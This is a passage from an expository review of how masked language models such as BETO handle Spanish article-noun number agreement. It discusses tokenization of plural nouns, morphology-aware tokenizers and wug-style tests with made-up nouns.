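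An experimenter can report the sum of the two probabilities next to the log-odds. A low sum is a reason for caution, since Newman and colleagues found that BERT's agreement errors were concentrated among verbs with low probabilities. The comparison can still be meaningful, as Gulordava and colleagues showed with nonsense sentences. Excluding nouns with a low sum would be a poor solution because it would probably remove many rare nouns, which are the most useful for testing whether the model has learned more than familiar phrases.

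### What a table of word pairs could achieve

Because the article is next to the noun, a table of word-pair counts could pass much of the test. If *las mujeres* occurs thousands of times in the training text and *la mujeres* almost never, the table gives the right answer without any information about plurals in general.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) measured how well this strategy works in English. The benchmark has eight types of item for agreement between a noun and *this*, *that*, *these* or *those*, with 1,000 sentence pairs per type. In four types the noun changes ("Craig explored that grocery store" or "stores"), and in the other four the determiner changes ("Carl cures those horses" or "that horses"). In each group of four, two types have irregular nouns such as *mouse* and *mice*, two have an adjective between the determiner and the noun, as in "those lucky guys",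 and one type has both.

They tested a 5-gram model, which estimates the next word from counts of sequences of up to five words, and three neural models that read from left to right. The 5-gram model's counts came from 3.1 billion tokens of English, about as much text as BETO had. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four item types in each column.

| Model | Determiner next to noun | Adjective in between |
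|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 85–90% | 50–55% |
| LSTM | 82–92% | 76–87% |
| Transformer-XL | 81–92% | 77–86% |
| GPT-2 | 93–100% | 88–96% |

When the determiner and noun were adjacent, the 5-gram model did about as well as the LSTM. With an adjective in between, the 5-gram model's accuracy fell almost to chance, because a particular sequence of determiner, adjective and noun is much rarer than a particular determiner-noun pair. The neural models lost only three to five percentage points on average. Accuracy near 90% on adjacent words is therefore weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, and the neural models' result with an adjective is much stronger evidence.

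This control does not work in Spanish, because the adjective in a phrase such as *las nuevas naranjas* ("the new oranges") is also plural. A Spanish test has to rely instead on nouns that never occurred in the training text, because a table of word pairs has no entry for them. Warstadt and colleagues also recommend testing models with invented words.

### *Crisis* and *agua*

Some nouns need separate treatment. *La crisis* and *las crisis* are both correct, so neither sign of the log-odds is an error. Jumelet and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in verbs by checking that changing a verb's number really makes a sentence ungrammatical. In Turkish it often does not, and when a plural subject came before its verb, the verb was singular in 84% of the cases they counted. A benchmark that treated the singular verb as an error would therefore penalise models for ordinary Turkish.

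Nouns such as *crisis* can still be useful as a baseline, because their log-odds show which article the model assigns a higher probability when the noun's form doesn't determine the article. But usage also differs from noun to noun. People may write about one crisis more often than several, for example, so the experimenter would have to average over many such nouns.

Nouns like *crisis*, which have the same form in the singular and plural, can also show whether the model treats every final *-s* as a plural ending. If it does, *crisis* should score well above the baseline. A singular noun that ends in *s*, such as *país* ("country") or *mes* ("month"), is a clearer test because only the singular article is correct. A model that relied on the last letter alone would fail by preferring *los país* to *el país*.

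*Agua* ("water") causes a different problem because it is one of the feminine nouns that take *el* in the singular (*el agua*, but *las aguas*). The usual feminine pair, *la* and *las*, does not work for the singular, since *la agua* and *las agua* are both wrong. Comparing *el* with *las* works for both *agua* and *aguas*, but this pair needs its own baseline because the model's bias between *el* and *las* may differ from its bias between *la* and *las*.

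The same nouns can reveal gender errors. A model that had learned from *el agua* that *agua* is masculine would give *los* a higher probability than *las* before *aguas*. *Los* has the right number but the wrong gender, so a test that compares only *las* with *la* would miss the error.

### Determiners in other tests

BLiMP compares the probabilities of whole sentences, so a general preference for one determiner can affect its results too. If *that* is more common than *those*, "Carl cures that horses" has an advantage before the model reaches the noun. Warstadt and colleagues also tried scoring only the noun, comparing the probability of *horses* after *those* and after *that*. This corresponds to the second term of the Bayes equation, so the general preference doesn't affect the comparison. The methods gave broadly similar results overall, but Transformer-XL did much worse on determiners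 when whole sentences were scored. The researchers suggest that irrelevant words at the end often changed which sentence it rated more probable. Scoring a masked article avoids this problem because it uses the probabilities at only one position.

BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for implausible meanings and too little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues accept that some sentences are implausible, but argue that the comparison is fair because both members of a pair are equally so. This answers the criticism about meaning but not the one about variety. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how training examples influence a model's grammatical choices, still uses all eight of BLiMP's determiner types.

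Pérez-Mayos, Táboas García and colleagues (2021) describe the Spanish test most similar to the article test in *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models*. One of their 26 sets of Spanish items combines a noun such as *gato* ("cat") with *el*, *la*, *los* and *las*. They scored the noun, which should be most probable after *el*. They also expected it to be more probable after *la*, which matches its number, or *los*, which matches its gender, than after *las*, which matches neither. Spanish grammar doesn't require this second ranking, since all three phrases are wrong, so a model could lose points without making a grammatical error.

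Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also tested BETO from left to right, masking the noun and everything after it. BETO averaged 67.9% over all Spanish items, compared with 72.3% for multilingual BERT and 78.5% for XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on far more text. These averages include much harder constructions, such as clauses nested inside other clauses, and there is no separate figure for determiners, so they don't conflict with BETO's high accuracy on masked articles, where the noun is visible and the model works as it did in training.

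Popa and colleagues report separate scores for determiners. RoBERT got all 129 pairs right for agreement with demonstratives (words like "this" and "these"), and all 129 for *cel*, an article that Romanian uses with adjectives. The demonstrative pairs are not trivial, since a GPT-2 model trained on about a million words of captions from children's videos scored 61% on them, and one trained on about ten million words scored 75%. The researchers also tested a model based on sequences of three words, but they give its accuracy only for the whole benchmark (55% to 62% on the hand-written items, depending on the training text), so it is unclear how many of the determiner pairs a model could solve from neighbouring words alone.

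MultiBLiMP is much larger, with 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages, but it covers only the agreement of subjects with verbs and participles, so it has no determiner items. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) reports that current models already handle subject-verb agreement well and uses it only as a control.

Researchers often score newer masked models on other kinds of task. *mmBERT* (2025) compares two recent multilingual models, mmBERT and EuroBERT, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) and on recognising paraphrases (PAWS-X). mmBERT did better on both, but a model can do well on these tasks without matching every article to its noun.

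## How splitting plural nouns into tokens affects the choice of article

BETO's tokenizer gives some plural nouns a separate token for the ending, as in naranja + ##s, but keeps others whole (*mujeres*) or splits them elsewhere (neuro + ##nas). Arnett and colleagues tested whether this difference affects BETO's choice between plural and singular articles. They found no sign that a separate ending helped. Nouns like *naranjas* did not score best, and *mujeres* did not score better once it too had a separate ending.

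### Three groups of nouns

Arnett and colleagues extracted plural nouns and their singular forms from the AnCora treebanks, collections of Spanish text with grammatical annotations. They kept only nouns whose plural is the singular plus *-s* or *-es*. This excludes *lápices*, because the *z* of *lápiz* changes to *c*, and *crisis*, which is the same in the singular and plural. They also dropped misspellings and words missing from the dictionary of the Real Academia Española, and a native speaker marked the gender of each plural.

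The remaining 2,382 nouns fall into three groups. BETO's vocabulary contains 1,247 of the plurals as single tokens. The tokenizer splits another 508 at the morpheme boundary and 627 elsewhere.

The groups differ in more than the position of the split. BETO's tokenizer always takes the longest match from the left, so it splits *neuronas* inside the stem only because the singular *neurona* has no vocabulary entry. If it had one, the split would be neurona + ##s. For plurals in *-s*, the non-morphemic group therefore consists of nouns that the tokenizer splits in both the singular and the plural, and these tend to be the rarer nouns.

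### Giving the same noun different tokens

To compare different splits of the same noun, Arnett and colleagues used artificial segmentation, which means bypassing the tokenizer and supplying the tokens directly. They took the token or tokens of the singular and added a token for the plural ending. For example, *mujeres* became mujer + ##es, and *patronos* ("employers"), which the tokenizer splits into patr + ##onos, became patr + ##ono + ##s.

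BETO never received mujer + ##es in training, because its tokenizer always turns *mujeres* into one token. It did receive mujer as a whole word and ##es at the end of other words.

The 508 morphemic plurals already had the desired split, so only the other 1,874 needed artificial segmentation. Each form appeared with a definite and an indefinite pair of articles, for a total of 13,276 scores.

| Form of the noun | Nouns | Article pairs | Scores |
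|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 2,382 | 2 | 4,764 |
| Plural, original tokens | 2,382 | 2 | 4,764 |
| Plural, artificial segmentation | 1,874 | 2 | 3,748 |
| Total | | | 13,276 |

### Accuracy and log-odds

BETO preferred the plural article for nearly all plural nouns, whatever their tokens.

| Original tokens of the plural | Example | Accuracy, original tokens | Accuracy, artificial segmentation |
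|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | *mujeres* | 98% | 97% |
| Morphemic | naranja + ##s | 97% | – |
| Non-morphemic | neuro + ##nas | 98% | 96% |

The morphemic plurals had the lowest accuracy with original tokens, but only by one percentage point. That is about ten of their 1,016 scores, and the paper rounds to whole percentages. The table gives no good reason to think that a morphemic split is worse, but it is evidence against the idea that BETO needs one to choose the right article.

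Artificial segmentation made the results slightly worse. The error rate rose from about 2% to 3% for single-token plurals and from about 2% to 4% for non-morphemic ones. The change is clearer in the log-odds, where the mean for plural nouns fell from 3.95 with the original tokens to 3.38 with artificial segmentation. These means correspond to BETO giving the plural article about 52 times the probability of the singular one with the original tokens and about 29 times with artificial segmentation. If only the two articles were possible, the plural article's share would fall from 98.1% to 96.7%.

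The original scores had a standard deviation of 2.15 across nouns, almost four times the drop of 0.57. The two means may cover slightly different nouns, since the paper does not state whether the first includes the 508 morphemic plurals.

### What the mixed-effects models add

Each noun contributes four or six scores to the data, and these are not independent. If BETO has an unusually strong preference for *las* before one noun, several of that noun's scores will be high. An ordinary regression would treat them as separate pieces of evidence and overstate its certainty. A mixed-effects model avoids this by estimating a separate baseline for each noun, along with the effects that the researchers want to measure. For the original tokens, the model has roughly this form:

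log-odds = a + b·(plural) + c·(group) + d·(plural × group) + e·(article type) + noun baseline + phrase baseline + error

The term *b* measures how much higher the score is for plurals than for singulars. The interaction term *d* allows that difference to vary between the three groups. If the way a plural splits affects agreement, *d* should differ from zero.

Arnett and colleagues fitted the model with and without *d* and compared how well the two versions matched the data, using a chi-squared statistic equal to twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. With three groups, *d* adds two parameters, so a statistic above 5.99 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. They obtained 6.54 (p = .04), so the groups probably differ, but the evidence is weak for a data set of this size, and the researchers call the effect quite small.

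Two more tests concerned artificial segmentation. The first compared artificially segmented plurals with singulars and gave a statistic of 11,988, far above the 3.84 needed for significance, so adding ##s or ##es clearly moved the scores towards the plural article. The second compared plurals with their original tokens to plurals with artificial ones and gave 141.81. The drop from 3.95 to 3.38 is therefore very unlikely to be chance, although it rarely changes which article BETO prefers.

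### How frequency complicates the comparison

Single-token plurals are more frequent on average, so models might do well on them because they are common, not because they are unsplit. Arnett and colleagues looked up 2,071 of the plurals in frequency counts from a corpus of more than three million spoken words. Which of the three groups a plural belonged to explained 33% of the variance in log frequency. Single-token plurals were 0.59 higher on the log scale than morphemic plurals, and non-morphemic plurals were 0.18 lower than morphemic ones. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but single-token plurals would be about 3.9 times as frequent as morphemic ones with base 10, and about 1.8 times as frequent with natural logarithms.

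The researchers then added log frequency to the mixed-effects model. The interaction between group and number remained (χ² = 11.24, p = .004), so frequency, as they measured it, does not fully explain the difference between the groups.

The model also contained an interaction between frequency and number, with a coefficient of −0.35. This is the difference between two slopes. Suppose the log-odds of plural nouns change by *s* for each unit of log frequency. The log-odds of singular nouns then change by *s* − 0.35. The paper reports the difference but not *s*, and several values would fit:

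| Slope for plurals (*s*) | Slope for singulars | Effect of higher frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.15 | both improve |
| 0 | −0.35 | only singulars improve |
| −0.10 | −0.45 | singulars improve, plurals get slightly worse |

In each row, the gap between singular and plural grows by 0.35, so BETO distinguishes them better for frequent nouns. Arnett and colleagues report that more frequent singular nouns had more negative scores, meaning a stronger preference for the correct article. For plural nouns, the coefficient alone does not show whether frequency helps.

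All these counts come from speech, not from BETO's training text. A noun that is common in official documents may be rare in conversation. The speech corpus is also about a thousand times smaller than the training text, so a noun that occurs once in speech could have occurred a thousand times in training. The 311 plurals without a count are probably rare in speech, and differences between groups would be easiest to detect on rare nouns.

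This mismatch weakens the control because BETO's vocabulary reflects frequency in written text. A noun's group therefore carries some information, missing from the speech counts, about how often the noun appeared in BETO's training text. Part of the effect that remained after the control could still be due to frequency. Counts from the training text would provide a better test. Artificial segmentation has less of this problem because it changes the tokens without changing the noun or its frequency in the training text.

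### Does BETO know a rule for plurals?

Arnett and colleagues took the success of artificial segmentation as a sign that BETO had learned something like rules for morphemes. The result does rule out the simple explanation that BETO relies on a stored link between the token mujeres and *las*, because that token is absent from the input. The token mujer alone makes *la* more likely, so the added ##es must reverse the preference, although it never followed mujer in BETO's training data.

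The new element is the combination of tokens, however, and not the word. BETO met *mujer* many times and could learn from its contexts that it is a feminine noun. Made-up nouns are a harder test, because the model has no such knowledge of them. (Haley reported in 2020 that BETO can extend number agreement to new words.)

BETO might also ignore the stem. If ##s and ##es follow a gap mostly in plural phrases, the model could choose plural articles by associating them directly with these tokens. Spanish speakers also associate these endings with plurals, but they know that *hablas* is a verb and that the plural of *mujer* is *mujeres*, not *mujers*. To test whether BETO uses the stem, an experimenter could replace it with a mask token and leave the ending visible. If the log-odds stayed just as high, the stem would be contributing little. The experimenter could also supply the wrong ending,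 as in mujer + ##s. A model that treated any final ##s as a plural marker would favor plural articles as strongly as it does with the correct form.

The design also leaves the value of the morphemic boundary unknown, because one combination is missing.

| | Split at the morpheme boundary | Split elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | naranja + ##s (97%) | neuro + ##nas (98%) |
| New to the model | mujer + ##es (96–97%) | not tested |

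Every artificial split was both unfamiliar and morphemic. The drop of 0.57 in the log-odds might therefore come entirely from the unfamiliar sequence. It is equally possible that unfamiliarity lowers the log-odds much more and that the morphemic boundary offsets most of that reduction. If unfamiliar splits elsewhere in the word, such as muj + ##eres, had mean log-odds of 2.4, the morphemic boundary would add about 1.0, whereas a mean of 3.4 would imply that it adds nothing. The pieces of these splits would have to exist in BETO's vocabulary, and each split would have to produce as many tokens as the morphemic one, because artificial segmentation also lengthens the input by a token in both of the study's examples.

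Comparing naranja + ##s with neuro + ##nas doesn't isolate the effect of the split, since these are different nouns with different frequencies. Their scores may be similar because the final token of *neuronas* still ends in *-s*, and BETO can learn that ##nas usually ends a plural, just as it can learn this about ##s. A non-morphemic split in Spanish rarely removes the evidence of number from the input, but it spreads that evidence over more kinds of token, each of which BETO has to learn separately. With three billion words of training text, even fairly rare endings may occur often enough for that.

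Arnett and colleagues acknowledge that a harder task might reveal differences between the kinds of split that don't show up when accuracy is close to 100%. They also found that all types of plural had similar positions on the axis that best separated singular from plural in BETO's internal vectors. This is compatible with a single mechanism for all plurals but does not establish one.

### Spanish models trained on morphological tokens

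Artificial segmentation gives a trained model combinations of tokens that it did not see in training. A model trained from the start with a tokenizer that follows morphemes might benefit more from morphological tokens. Táboas García, Przybyła and Wanner (2025), in *Exploring morphology-aware tokenization*, compared Spanish masked language models trained with two kinds of tokenizer. They object that a study of noun plurals alone is too narrow to show the general effect of morphological tokens.

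They adapted a program that divides words into morphemes, giving it 50,000 Spanish words and a list of known prefixes and endings. They ran it over a large body of text and applied byte pair encoding to the divided text, so that the resulting tokens tended to match morphemes. They also trained a standard tokenizer on the same text without the divisions. Both tokenizers had vocabularies of 50,000 tokens. The morphology-aware tokenizer produced an average of 1.45 tokens per word, compared with 1.12 for the standard one. The model using the morphology-aware tokenizer took 91 hours to train, compared with 53 for the model using the standard one.

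This tokenizer does not always isolate the plural ending, though. It splits *nubes* ("clouds") into nub + es and *caminos* ("paths") into camin + os. Both splits are non-morphemic by Arnett and colleagues' criterion, because the singulars are *nube* and *camino*. The hand-made reference divisions that Táboas García and colleagues used to judge their tokenizer don't split off the plural *-s* of nouns either. Their tokenizer gives the model a small set of recurring endings, such as *os*, *as* and *es*, where the standard tokenizer often keeps the plural whole.

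The models also differed in which tokens were hidden during training. The standard model used separate masking, which selects tokens independently, so it may have to predict one part of a word while the rest is visible. For the morphology-aware tokenizer, the researchers tried whole-word masking and a left-to-right method. The left-to-right method hides the selected token and everything after it in the same word, so selecting camin also hides os, but selecting os leaves camin visible.

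The agreement test items come from the Spanish test set of Pérez-Mayos and colleagues. They cover the agreement of nouns with articles and adjectives, and of subjects with verbs and other parts of the predicate. The table includes BETO, tested for comparison.

| Model | Tokenizer | Masking in training | Agreement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | standard | separate tokens | 86.4% |
| Morphology-aware | morphological | left to right within the word | 92.6% |
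| Morphology-aware | morphological | whole word | 74.5% |
| BETO | standard | whole word | 91.3% |

Táboas García and colleagues attribute the gain from 86.4% to 92.6% to the tokenizer, but the two models also differ in masking method. With the morphological tokenizer held constant, changing the masking method changed accuracy by 18 percentage points, about three times that gain. The researchers trained a model with the standard tokenizer and left-to-right masking, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but they dropped it before the agreement tests because it predicted text less well than the one with separate masking.

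BETO makes the pattern harder to interpret. It uses a standard tokenizer and whole-word masking, the masking method that did worst with morphological tokens, yet it scored within 1.3 points of the best model. BETO was trained on different text, so the comparison is not controlled either, but it shows that a model can be good at Spanish agreement without morphological tokens. The paper gives no separate score for agreement between articles and nouns. That agreement may be so easy that most of the differences between models come from other constructions.

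On other tasks, the gains from the morphology-aware model were smaller or mixed. It guessed the last word of a passage correctly 40.0% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the standard model, and scored 0.4 to 2.5 points higher on inference, paraphrase and sentence similarity. The paper reports BETO's scores on three of these sentence tasks, and BETO beat both models on all three. The standard model predicted text better, with a best score of 0.657 bits per byte, compared with 0.781 for the morphology-aware model (lower is better). This measure accounts for the different lengths of the tokens.

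Morphological tokens may be more useful when there is little text to learn from. In *Hints on the data for language modeling of synthetic languages with transformers*, Zevallos and Bel (2023) trained models on at most six million tokens in five languages. Using a tokenizer trained on words divided by hand lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each token, from 162 to 95 in Turkish and from 210 to 103 in Quechua. Perplexities are hard to compare between tokenizers because smaller tokens can be easier to predict, but the Quechua model's score for labelling parts of speech and names also rose, from about 0.8 to more than 0.9. BETO was trained on roughly 500 times as much text, so it had far more chances to learn each plural as a separate item.

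### Deliberately wrong morphemes

A morphological tokenizer usually produces more tokens than a standard one and splits words more consistently. Either property could help a model even if the splits were in the wrong places. Two studies of other languages isolated the effect of correct splits with a scrambled control, a tokenizer that makes the same number of splits in the same words but puts them in the wrong places. This control corresponds to the condition missing from the Spanish design, except that the model learns from the wrong splits during training.

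Antall and Saha (2026), in *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?*, worked with Tagalog, which can mark a verb by inserting a syllable into its root. For example, *sulat* ("write") becomes *sumulat* ("wrote"). Their tokenizer represents *sumulat* as *sulat* plus a marker for the inserted *um*. The scrambled version removes a different stretch of letters and may produce *smulat* plus a marker for *u*, but it splits a given word the same way every time.

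The correct tokenizer improved translation over byte pair encoding by 0.84 to 3.40 points on a measure of overlap with a reference translation, depending on how finely the tokenizers split the text. The scrambled tokenizer did about as well as the correct one. The researchers tested both at two settings, and the correct one scored 0.06 points lower at one and 0.66 points higher at the other. Both differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. On recognising names, the scrambled tokenizer scored slightly lower than the correct one, but the correct one did not beat byte pair encoding.

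The result was different for Amharic. Its words combine a root of consonants with a pattern of vowels, so *säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbari* ("breaker") share the root *s-b-r*. Because Amharic script writes a consonant and the vowel after it as one character, no ordinary tokenizer can give the two words a shared token for the root. In *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, Antall and Saha (2026) built a tokenizer that gives words with the same root a shared token, and a control that assigns roots to words at random.

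Their model scored 9.1 points higher at recognising names with correct roots than with byte pair encoding. Random roots produced 4.3 points of that gain, and correct roots added another 4.9. When they repeated the experiment with new code and a different way of finding roots, correct roots again beat random ones, by 4.7 points, but the root tokenizer did worse than byte pair encoding overall. Comparing only with byte pair encoding would have suggested that morphology helped in the first experiment and hurt in the second, although correct roots contributed almost the same amount in both.

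The results may differ because an ordinary tokenizer hides more in one language than in the other, but the tasks and methods also differ. All the models in these main comparisons were much smaller than BETO, which has 110 million parameters. Those in the Tagalog study and the Amharic name tests had at most about two million. Neither study tested number agreement, but they show that a gain over a standard tokenizer is weak evidence that correct morphemes help, unless a control with incorrect morphemes fails to produce the same gain. Táboas García and colleagues had no such control.

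### Turkish and Hebrew verbs

Spanish nouns mark the plural with an ending, and most tokenizers leave that ending recognizable. *Modelling the Morphology of Verbal Paradigms* (Samo and Merlo, 2026) examines verbs in Turkish and Hebrew. Turkish works in a similar way to Spanish, adding separate endings to a verb to make it passive or causative ("to make someone write"). Hebrew often marks the same distinctions by changing the pattern in which the root's consonants appear.

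Each puzzle consisted of seven sentences, and a small network had to choose the eighth from four candidates. The sentences contained active, passive, causative and causative-passive verbs. The network received only the vectors that an existing language model had computed for each sentence, so it could succeed only if those vectors recorded the form of the verb.

For Turkish, two models gave similar results, although a BERT model split verbs into 1.9 tokens on average and Electra split them into about four to seven. For Hebrew, the results varied widely by model. AlephBERT, which was trained for Hebrew, averaged 0.835 on a scale from 0 to 1. Electra, which Samo and Merlo describe as multilingual, split Hebrew almost entirely into single letters and averaged 0.333, not far above chance.

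Samo and Merlo conclude that Hebrew needs tokens that keep the form of the verb intact. However, AlephBERT used only 1.3 tokens per verb, so it mostly received whole verbs, and its success is little evidence about splits at morpheme boundaries. They also compared existing models rather than retraining one model with different tokenizers. Electra's vocabulary is dominated by languages in Latin script, so it may have learned less Hebrew. Given only the verb from each sentence, Electra came much closer to AlephBERT, though it still confused the causative with its passive. Splitting verbs into single letters therefore preserved much of the information, but Electra did not use it well in full sentences.

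The Turkish result agrees with the Spanish one. When a language marks a distinction with a regular ending, models can learn it whether words are kept whole or split into large or small pieces.

### Alignment and performance across many languages

If splitting words at morpheme boundaries were generally important, languages whose tokenizers do this should have better models. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) starts from the observation that models do worse on agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which string together many endings with one function each, than on fusional languages, where one ending often combines several functions. One proposed reason was that tokenizers split agglutinative words in the wrong places.

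They measured how often tokenizers placed a boundary where a morpheme ends, using annotated words from 22 languages and excluding words that were not split. The average was 66.3% for agglutinative languages and 53.3% for fusional ones, the opposite of what the explanation requires. The measure also was not significantly related to perplexity. The amount of training text was a better explanation, because some languages need more bytes than others to express the same content, so files of the same size contain different amounts of information. In models whose training data was adjusted for this, the gap between the two types of language was no longer statistically significant.

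Táboas García and colleagues point out that this analysis compares different languages, not different tokenizers for the same language. A language with a well-aligned tokenizer can have a weak model for unrelated reasons, so a better-aligned tokenizer might still help Spanish despite the lack of correlation across languages.

Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, extended the comparison to more languages and to seven tasks, including the subject-verb agreement pairs of MultiBLiMP. Because a tokenizer that splits *books* into single letters places a boundary before the *-s* but also between all the other letters, they used a stricter score, precision, which is the share of the tokenizer's boundaries that are correct. Alignment explained 2.4% of the variation in performance when measured by the more lenient score and 0.5%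 when measured by precision, and better alignment went with slightly worse performance. The models in this analysis all predict text from left to right, so it does not directly cover masked models such as BETO.

Producing word forms is harder than recognising them, since a model has to supply the ending itself. *Morphemes without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider et al., 2026) examined this ability in Arabic, which builds words from roots and patterns as Hebrew does. It found that a morphologically aligned tokenizer was neither necessary nor sufficient for large language models to produce correct forms.

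## Agreement with made-up nouns

A made-up noun is new to the model as a word, unlike a familiar noun that artificial segmentation has split into new tokens. If a model matches verbs or articles to made-up nouns, it must have learned something that extends beyond individual words. Psychologists first used made-up words this way to test children.

### The wug test

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Berko showed children aged four to seven a picture of a bird-like animal and told them it was a wug. Next to it were two more of the animals. The experimenter said that there were now two of them and asked the child to complete the sentence "There are two ___". The answers of twelve adults served as the standard.

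A child who says *witches* may have memorised the word, but a child who has never heard *gutches* and still gives it as the plural of *gutch* must be applying a rule. The same reasoning applies to language models, as long as the made-up word does not appear in their training text.

In the test, 91% of the children gave the correct plural *wugs*, and between 79% and 86% gave *luns*, *tors* and *kras*. Only 36% gave *tasses* as the plural of *tass*, although 91% knew that the plural of *glass* is *glasses*. Most of the others repeated *tass* unchanged. Berko concluded that these children had a simpler rule than adults, in which a word ending in an *s*-like sound is already plural. A test with real words would not have revealed this, because the children's correct answers for *glasses* suggest that they knew the whole rule.

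### Haley's test in five languages

Haley (2020), in *This is a BERT. Now there are several of them*, adapted the wug test to masked language models. Berko's children had to produce a plural, but Haley supplied the plural and hid the verb. In "the biks ___", a model that recognises *biks* as plural should give *laugh* a higher probability than *laughs*. (*Bik* is one of Berko's words.)

The sentences came from Marvin and Linzen's templates, which fluent speakers translated into French, Spanish, Dutch and German. Haley replaced the subjects with made-up nouns, 24 for each language. Fluent speakers invented the nouns for every language except German, where a new noun has no single predictable plural. *Bett* ("bed") becomes *Betten*, for example, but *Brett* ("board") becomes *Bretter* and *Fett* ("fat") becomes *Fette*. Haley therefore took the German nouns from *Inflecting when there's no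 majority* (McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez, 2020), a study that asked speakers for the plurals of words such as *Bral* and *Spert*. For each noun, Haley used the plural that speakers chose most often.

In half the tests, a first sentence introduced the noun in the singular, as in "This is a bik. the biks ___". The table gives accuracy on the simplest sentences, where the verb directly follows the subject. Half the subjects were singular, so guessing would score 50%.

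| Model | Language | Real nouns | Real nouns, introduced | Made-up nouns | Made-up nouns, introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 100% | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| CamemBERT | French | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| FlauBERT | French | 92% | 97% | 89% | 98% |
| BETO | Spanish | 98% | 87% | 90% | 80% |
| BERTje | Dutch | 100% | 98% | 85% | 79% |
| deepset | German | 100% | 100% | 70% | 72% |
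| dbmdz | German | 100% | 99% | 75% | 79% |

Every model did much better than chance on made-up nouns, so all of them could use something other than memorised phrases. Without the introduction, however, accuracy outside French was between 8 and 30 percentage points lower than on real nouns. The German models did worst, as one would expect because German plurals are irregular. Haley reports no human scores on these sentences, so we don't know how much of the drop is specific to the models. Gulordava and colleagues found that Italian speakers also made more agreement errors when sentences made no sense.

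The English score is the easiest to interpret because *the* has the same form in the singular and the plural, so the model had to get the number from *bik* or *biks*. Its accuracy averaged 87% and was 19 percentage points higher on plurals than on singulars, or roughly 97% compared with 78%. The model may have been less accurate on singulars because they have no ending of their own in English.

### Why introducing the noun seldom helped

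A person who reads "This is a bik" learns that *bik* is singular and can infer that *biks* is its plural. The model's parameters don't change during the test, but its layers can pass information from the first sentence to the second, so in principle it could make the same inference. It would have to connect *bik* with *biks*, detect that *bik* went with a singular verb, and predict a plural verb for *biks*. The tokenizer can make the first step harder by splitting the two forms into different pieces.

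Only FlauBERT improved by a statistically significant amount on made-up nouns. It also improved on real nouns, which it didn't need to be taught, so the extra sentence probably helped for some reason other than teaching the model a new word.

BETO's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on real nouns and 10 on made-up ones, and the similar losses suggest that the problem was the extra sentence, not the unfamiliar noun. Haley suspects that some models matched the verb to the first sentence, where the noun and the verb are both singular. In that case the additional errors would all be on plural subjects, and BETO's accuracy on these would have fallen by about 20 points. Haley doesn't give separate figures for plural subjects. One way to check would be to begin with a singular sentence about something else, such as "This is a dog", and see whether the errors remain.

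### *Comanas*, unknown words and capital letters

Haley also looked at which made-up nouns caused errors. BETO treated the plural *comanas* as singular half the time. Arnett and colleagues point out that BETO's tokenizer splits this word into *coman* + *##as* instead of separating the final *-s*. Neither piece clearly marks a plural noun, since *coman* is a form of the verb *comer* ("to eat") and *-as* also ends singular verbs such as *hablas*.

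The position of the split probably doesn't fully explain the results. BETO chose the right article for 98% of real plurals with a non-morphemic split, such as neuro + ##nas. In German, Haley found no clear relationship between how well the tokens matched the morphemes and whether the model chose the right verb. Haley suggests that how often the last token serves as a plural ending in ordinary text may matter more.

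In Dutch, the tokenizer caused some of the errors. It could not split four of the 24 nouns into known pieces and replaced them with a general token for unknown words. BERTje then chose a singular verb for their plural forms 93% of the time. Excluding these four nouns raises its accuracy without an introduction from 85% to 93%. The two figures imply an accuracy of about 45% on the four nouns, as expected if the model usually chose a singular verb for both singular and plural nouns. The original score therefore understates what BERTje had learned about Dutch plurals.

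The German models' errors were mostly plurals treated as singulars, and they were concentrated in particular words. The two German-only models each chose the wrong verb more than 70% of the time for many plurals, but the right one more than 70% of the time for most of the others. An average accuracy of 70% or 75% therefore combines plurals that the model gets right fairly reliably with plurals that it reliably gets wrong.

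The models also made more errors on real German nouns when Haley removed their capital letters. Accuracy fell from 100% to 79% for the deepset model, 89% for dbmdz and 90% for multilingual BERT. German capitalizes every noun, and these models are case-sensitive, so the tokenizer gives *frauen* different tokens from *Frauen* ("women"). A perfect score on correctly written nouns can thus depend partly on the model having seen those exact tokens in training.

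### The article gives the number away

The Spanish and French scores are weaker evidence of agreement with the noun than the English score, because the visible article can show whether the verb should be singular or plural. In *las comanas* ___, for example, *las* is plural, so a model could ignore the noun and still choose the right verb every time. In French, *les* is plural, and *le* and *la* are singular. CamemBERT's 98% on made-up nouns may therefore show only that it can match a verb to an article. German has this problem only in part, since *der* and *das* mark a singular subject but *die* can be feminine singular or plural.

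BETO chose the wrong verb in 10% of the sentences with made-up nouns, although the article always showed whether the subject was singular or plural. It therefore can't have been relying on the article alone. In the training data, the article and the noun nearly always agree, so a model has little reason to learn which of them to use when one is unclear. BETO may also have treated *las comanas* as a pronoun and a verb, like *la notas*, in which case *las* would not indicate a plural subject.

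Arnett and colleagues cite Haley's study as evidence that BETO can extend number agreement to new words. The study supports this only in a weak sense. BETO can usually choose the right verb after a new noun, but the result doesn't show that it gets the number from the noun's ending.

There are two ways to remove the leak. One is to keep the verb as the target and replace the article with a word that has only one form, such as Spanish *qué* ("which") in *¿Qué mujer llega?* ("Which woman is arriving?") and *¿Qué mujeres llegan?* The other is to hide the article and use it as the target, as Arnett and colleagues did with real nouns, so that the noun is the only evidence of number.

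### Hiding the determiner before a made-up noun

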